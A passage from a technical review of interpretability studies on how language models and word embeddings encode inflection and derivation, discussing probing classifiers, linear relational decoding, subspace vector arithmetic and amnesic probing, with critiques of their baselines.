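Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. At each layer they trained simple classifiers to predict a word's lemma and its inflectional category, such as plural or past tense. In English, a linear classifier identified the inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy in every layer. Accuracy was lowest in Turkish, at 80% to 90%. Lemma accuracy started high and declined with depth, falling from 95% to 25% in Turkish.

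Control tasks assigned each word form a random label. The inflection classifiers beat their controls by 40 to 60 percentage points, so they did more than memorise words. For lemmas, the advantage was close to zero even in early layers, where accuracy was 80% or more. In two models with copies saved during training, accuracy for inflection was already high in the earliest copies.

The random labels are unrelated to word endings, so they don't measure how much the classifier relies on them. When a model splits a word into pieces, Li and Subramani use the vector of the last piece. If "jumped" becomes "jump" and "ed", that piece is the ending itself, and the classifier can read the past tense from its spelling. Neighbouring words give further clues, as "these" does in "these cats". Scoring irregular forms such as "mice" and "wrote" separately would at least remove the help from the ending.

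Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, studied rules, not labels. They prompted GPT-J with examples of a relation from BATS, the analogy set, such as singular and plural, and let it complete a new pair. Let $s$ be the vector of the given word in a middle layer and $o$ the final vector from which the model predicts its answer. They approximated everything in between by one matrix:

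$$o\approx W s,\qquad W=\text{average of }\frac{\partial o}{\partial s}\text{ over other example words}.$$

The derivatives measure how a small change in each number of $s$ changes each number of $o$. Xia and Kalita counted a prediction as correct if $Ws$ led to the same first token as the full model. Predictions were correct 90% of the time for 14 morphological relations and 40% for the others, such as countries and their languages or animals and their young. Adding a constant vector to $Ws$ raised these figures to 95% and 61%. Adding a constant vector to $s$ without using the matrix worked quite well for relations of meaning but failed for morphology.

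This does not contradict the evidence for constant shifts in word2vec, because the two claims are different. The word2vec shifts are between vectors in one table, such as those for "cat" and "cats", while $s$ and $o$ come from different layers, which may represent the same word in different ways.

Copying may also account for much of the 90%. If the model's answer to "righteous" begins with a token for the stem, a matrix that only passes on the stem is scored as correct. Xia and Kalita counted how often the matrix produced a complete derived or inflected form, and found that it did so for all 42 plurals but for only 23 of 43 words in -tion and 7 of 48 in -ness. For -ness, 35 of the predictions were bare stems. Copying could explain why a constant vector fails on morphology, since such a vector can't carry the identity of each stem from a middle layer to the last one. A useful baseline would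 be the share of answers that begin with the same token as the given word.

The results were good except for prefixes. The plural result was also weaker in other languages. In Llama-7b, the matrix alone reproduced 56% of plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

Constant shifts do appear within suitable subspaces of the vectors. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) identified such subspaces in Llama-2-7b using attention heads, the components of a model that move information between tokens. Some heads copy word meanings and others copy the literal tokens. Arithmetic such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gave the right answer 80% of the time after a transformation based on the meaning-copying heads, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. With the token-copying heads, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing". Feucht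 and colleagues describe the information from these token heads as surface-level, so an inflectional analogy that works in this subspace may reflect spelling as much as grammar, as with fastText.

### Changing a vector and observing the output

A classifier can find information that a model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers can change the information and see whether the model's output changes too. Li and Subramani did part of this. They computed the average vectors for past-tense and -ing forms, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a word such as "jumped". In most models, moderate multiples were enough to switch their linear classifier's answer from "-ed" to "-ing".

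The classifier's design makes this almost inevitable. Suppose both categories have $m$ training words, with average vectors $\mu_{\text{ing}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ed}}$, and let $d=\mu_{\text{ing}}-\mu_{\text{ed}}$. Their classifier is a ridge regression, which multiplies the word's vector by one weight vector per category. The difference between these weight vectors is

$$w_{\text{ing}}-w_{\text{ed}}=m\,(X^\top X+\rho I)^{-1}d,$$

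where $X$ contains the training vectors and $\rho$ is a positive constant. Adding $t$ times $d$ to a vector changes the lead of "-ing" over "-ed" by

$$t\,m\,d^\top(X^\top X+\rho I)^{-1}d,$$

which is positive for any $t>0$, because the matrix in the middle is positive definite. A large enough $t$ will always put "-ing" ahead of "-ed", whatever the language model does with its vectors. The same would be true of two categories that someone had assigned by tossing a coin. The size of the effect at a fixed $t$ is still informative, particularly next to such a coin-toss control. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the experiment measures the classifier's response and not the text that the model produces.

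They also mention stronger evidence from Lasri and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that BERT, an older language model, relies on linear representations of grammatical number when it makes verbs agree with nouns. Nouns and verbs have separate subspaces for number, so a plot of both coloured by number might show no single plural group even though the model depends on the distinction.

Amnesic probing, a method from 2021, removes a property from the vectors and tests whether the model gets worse at its task. In the simplest case, if $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points from singular to plural, then

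$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

is the word's vector $h$ without that component. If "the cats" is then about as likely to continue with "is" as with "are", the model was using the direction. Removing a random direction instead shows how much damage any such change would do.

This kind of test is less useful for word2vec, where the score of a word $w$ with a neighbour $c$ is simply $u_w\cdot v_c$. Adding the shift from "cat" to "cats" to the vector of "dog" changes the score by

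$$(u_{\text{cats}}-u_{\text{cat}})\cdot v_c .$$

"Dog" doesn't appear in this expression, so the intervention would have the same effect on every word. One can still compare the expression with the real difference, $(u_{\text{dogs}}-u_{\text{dog}})\cdot v_c$, for neighbours such as "these", "many" and "this". If the two agree, the shifts for "cat" and "dog" affect predictions in the same way, even if the vectors differ in directions that hardly matter for these neighbours.

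Results from language models carry over to word embeddings only in part. Both kinds of model learn by predicting text, and simple linear methods easily recover inflection from both. But Li and Subramani, and Xia and Kalita, test whether a category or a rule is recoverable, not whether the vectors of different affixes are close together. The closest equivalent to a plot of morpheme vectors would be a comparison of tokens in a language model's input embedding table. GPT-J probably has suitable tokens, since the correct answers for un- in BATS begin with only seven different tokens. One could check whether its vector for "un" has neighbours such as "dis" and "in", although these tokens may also begin unrelated words, a problem similar to Morfessor's wrong cuts.
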